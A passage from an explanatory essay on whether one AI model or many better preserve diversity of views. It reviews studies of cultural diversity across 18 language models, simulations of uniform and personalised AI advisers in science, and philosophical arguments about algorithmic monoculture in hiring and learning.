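where *xₖ* and *yₖ* are the two answers to question *k*, and Δₖ is the largest possible gap between answers to it. A system's diversity is the average distance between its agents, here on a scale from 0 to 100. Its alignment is high when each agent is close to the most common answers in its own country.

Agents can give answers fairly close to those of their countries and still be too similar to each other. Suppose the most common answer to a question is 1 in one country and 4 in another. If the agents answer 2 and 3, each is one step away from its country's answer, but the agents are one step apart while the countries are three steps apart.

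The researchers repeated the test with 18 models. Diversity ranged from 20.4 for an older Qwen model to 36.1 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared with 44.1 for the countries' most common answers. More advanced models weren't reliably more diverse. For example, GPT-5.4 scored lower than the smaller GPT-5 mini. The correlation between diversity and alignment was −0.12, but 18 models are too few to rule out a moderate correlation in either direction.

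The human figure may exaggerate how much the countries differ. If 51% of people in one country agree with a statement and 51% in another disagree, the comparison treats the two countries as opposites. The models' scores probably also exaggerate the differences between their cultural roles, because random variation alone produced diversity scores of 7 to 15.

Xu and colleagues then calculated the results for every way of assigning the 18 models to the five roles, about 1.89 million combinations. The most diverse combination scored 1.65 points higher than the best single model, which closes about a fifth of the gap to the human figure. A more balanced combination scored 3.18 points higher than a comparable single model and was also better aligned. Mixing models therefore helps, but the choice of models matters more, since the gap between the best and worst single models was almost 16 points.

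In another test, the agents in each system again shared one model but could see one another's previous answers before responding. After one round, diversity fell in every system, by 1.27 points on average, while alignment usually rose slightly. No system regained its original diversity over five rounds. The experiment doesn't show whether agents using different models would have kept more of their differences.

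These differences might affect group decisions. When agents voted on which of 13 public projects to fund, the most diverse group of five cultures spread its votes more widely than the least diverse group. But the two groups represented different countries, so their diversity may not have been the cause.

### Gaps that a role can't fill

The "experts" inside a single model can't replace independent opinions because they share blind spots. *The Future of AI is Many, Not One*, by the philosophers Daniel Singer and Luca Garzino Demo, adds that these experts divide the work without checking each other's conclusions.

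Singer and Garzino Demo make a similar argument about asking a model to criticise itself. If its training text left out an interaction between two chemicals, the model will generally have the same gap when criticising its answer as it had when writing it.

Asking a single model to play different roles can still help. It may focus on incentives when playing an economist and on power when playing a political theorist, so each role can contribute something the other missed. Roles are useful when the model has relevant knowledge that it wouldn't bring up by default, but they can't supply knowledge it lacks.

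For decades, most researchers blamed stomach ulcers on excess acid, and an influential 1954 study seemed to rule out bacteria. A few kept studying the bacterial explanation, and in 1984 they published decisive evidence for it. An Overton model trained on the research of the 1970s might have listed bacteria as a minority view, but that wouldn't have ensured that anyone did the experiments.

Singer and Garzino Demo expect models with different training data and designs to make mistakes that are less alike. That is plausible, but buying models from different companies may not be enough to achieve this. In Kohli's test, nine models from seven developers were equivalent to only about 2.2 independent ones.

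### Uniform and personalised advice

A single system could also preserve diversity by giving each person advice that suits their situation. *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science* (Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin, 2026) simulates how this might affect research. In the main simulations, each of 100 scientists has a strategy of 20 yes-or-no decisions. The AI can advise on ten of these, such as how to analyse data, but not on the others, such as how to work with patients. In each round, a scientist may copy a successful colleague, try changing one decision within their own expertise, or ask the AI. They adopt a change only if it improves their results.

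The value of one decision can depend on others. Suppose analysis method A scores 10 with trial design X, and method B scores 8 with design Y, but the other two combinations score 3. The most successful scientist uses A and X. If an AI recommends A to someone who uses B and Y, switching would lower that person's score from 8 to 3. They reject the advice, but they have wasted a round they could have used to try something else.

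Fazelpour and colleagues compared three kinds of AI adviser:

| Adviser | What it recommends | When it helps in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | All ten AI-related decisions of the most successful scientist | When the two halves of the problem are largely separate and scientists use AI moderately |
| Randomised | The same decisions from a random scientist in the top 10% | When the two halves are largely separate |
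| Personalised | The one change that would help this scientist most | Across a wider range of problems |

The uniform adviser reduced diversity by 25% on average. This wasn't always harmful, because scientists sometimes converged on a better strategy. In other cases, they improved quickly at first but settled too early on a mediocre one. Communities with narrow expertise kept small gains, while those whose members could each explore 15 of the 20 decisions often ended up worse off than without AI.

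The personalised adviser sent scientists in different directions, and at low rates of use it maintained or slightly increased diversity. A further test supports the idea that fit matters: an adviser that chose the colleague whose decisions would work best for the scientist asking, then copied all ten of them, did substantially better than the uniform adviser.

The simulation gives personalisation an unrealistic advantage, because the adviser knows each scientist's full strategy and exactly what every change would achieve. The pattern held when the adviser sometimes made mistakes, but the scientists could still tell immediately whether its advice worked. They also had no beliefs that the adviser could pander to, so the simulation leaves out confirmation bias and polarisation.

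It doesn't include rival models either, but the randomised adviser gives some idea of how they might perform. If several models recommend different good methods without considering a scientist's other choices, they may help only with problems that divide neatly into separate parts. One model that understands the scientist's situation could then be more useful than several that don't.

### The case for uniformity

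So far, the question has been whether one model can provide enough diversity. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, the philosopher Brian Hedden and the computer scientist Manish Raghavan ask whether uniformity is as harmful as people think. They mainly discuss hiring and consider objections about exclusion, agency and information.

The objection about exclusion is that if all firms use the same algorithm, an applicant rejected by one firm will be rejected by all of them. Hedden and Raghavan reply that firms still have to fill their jobs. If ten firms with one job each rank twelve applicants in the same way, they hire the top ten and leave two without work. Ten different rankings would also leave two without work, though perhaps not the same two. Whether a shared algorithm is more likely to exclude a whole social group depends on how biased the available algorithms are. Bias may also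 be easier to detect when there is only one algorithm to examine.

The point about detecting bias also applies to knowledge and culture, since auditors could examine one model more thoroughly than twenty. The main reply doesn't apply, because ten readers who follow the same ranking of twelve novels can all read the first one, and nobody has to move on to the second. Hedden and Raghavan acknowledge this difference using film awards, where every jury could honour the same actor. They expect competition to limit the problem, because viewers would lose interest if every ceremony had the same winner. But readers who want a good novel don't have that reason to avoid each other's choices.

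The objection about agency has two opposite versions. A shared algorithm might make it harder for people to improve their prospects, or it might give everyone a single target to manipulate. Hedden and Raghavan answer that a good algorithm would consider new qualifications, and that people can also manipulate a firm's algorithm when each firm uses a different one. They add that many algorithms can favour wealthier people, who can afford to send more applications.

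People with time and money can compare several assistants, but a model that lists several views also helps people who use only one assistant. However, if there were only one model, anyone who wanted to spread a false claim would need to get only that model to repeat it.

Hedden and Raghavan take the objection about information more seriously. Separate algorithms that make different mistakes can together find better candidates than one algorithm. They answer that the algorithms can be combined into an "ensemble" that every firm uses. In simulations with 1,000 candidates, firms that shared the average of all their estimates made the best hires. Firms that used separate estimates did almost as well, and firms that shared a single ordinary estimate did worst.

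Averaging works because independent errors tend to cancel. In these simulations, one estimate has a typical error of 0.5, and the average of nine has a typical error of 0.5/√9, or about 0.17. If the nine estimates were as correlated as the models in Kohli's test, the error of their average would be about 0.34. Hedden and Raghavan acknowledge that real algorithms make similar mistakes, which also weakens the case for keeping them separate.

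An ensemble needs different sources to combine, so it can't replace creating them. Hedden and Raghavan doubt that firms could always build an ensemble in practice. Averaging the sources' answers is also the wrong method for many cultural questions, because a compromise may suit nobody. For these questions, an ensemble would have to keep the different answers and offer people a choice, as an Overton or steerable model does.

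### Learning separately

Hedden and Raghavan think the most compelling objection is that a shared system may stop exploring. Suppose two treatments are available, and each patient chooses the one with the better record so far. If the better treatment happens to do worse at first, everyone may abandon it, and nobody will collect the evidence that would correct the mistake.

They prove that, over a long enough period, a community divided into groups that see only their own results is more likely to produce enough evidence to identify the better option than one that shares all its results. The proof applies when anyone can choose any option regardless of what others do, which is usually true of books, explanations and research methods. So the objection is stronger for knowledge and culture than for hiring, where firms have to try lower-ranked people once others have hired the favourites.

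A single system could avoid the problem by exploring on purpose. Some algorithms give extra weight to options they have little data on, and Google and Netflix already experiment with what they show people. Users may also explore without meaning to, because they have different tastes or ignore recommendations. But deliberate exploration may drive users to a rival that explores less, as in Jagadeesan and colleagues' model.

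Groups that work independently miss what the others have learned. Suppose each group has a 20% chance of abandoning the better treatment for good. If everyone is in one group, the whole community has a 20% chance of getting the worse treatment. With five independent groups, the chance that all of them abandon the better one is only about 1 in 3,000. But on average, one group in five abandons it, so the expected share of patients who get the worse treatment is 20% either way.

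The division helps those patients only if the groups eventually compare results. It could make things worse at first, because each group has only a fifth of the data and chance results may mislead it more easily. Comparing results also takes effort. *The Future of AI is Many, Not One* notes that people with different methods and assumptions have more trouble coordinating and communicating. Singer and Garzino Demo expect AI agents to avoid most of this trouble, but the people who use those agents would still have to understand one another's evidence.
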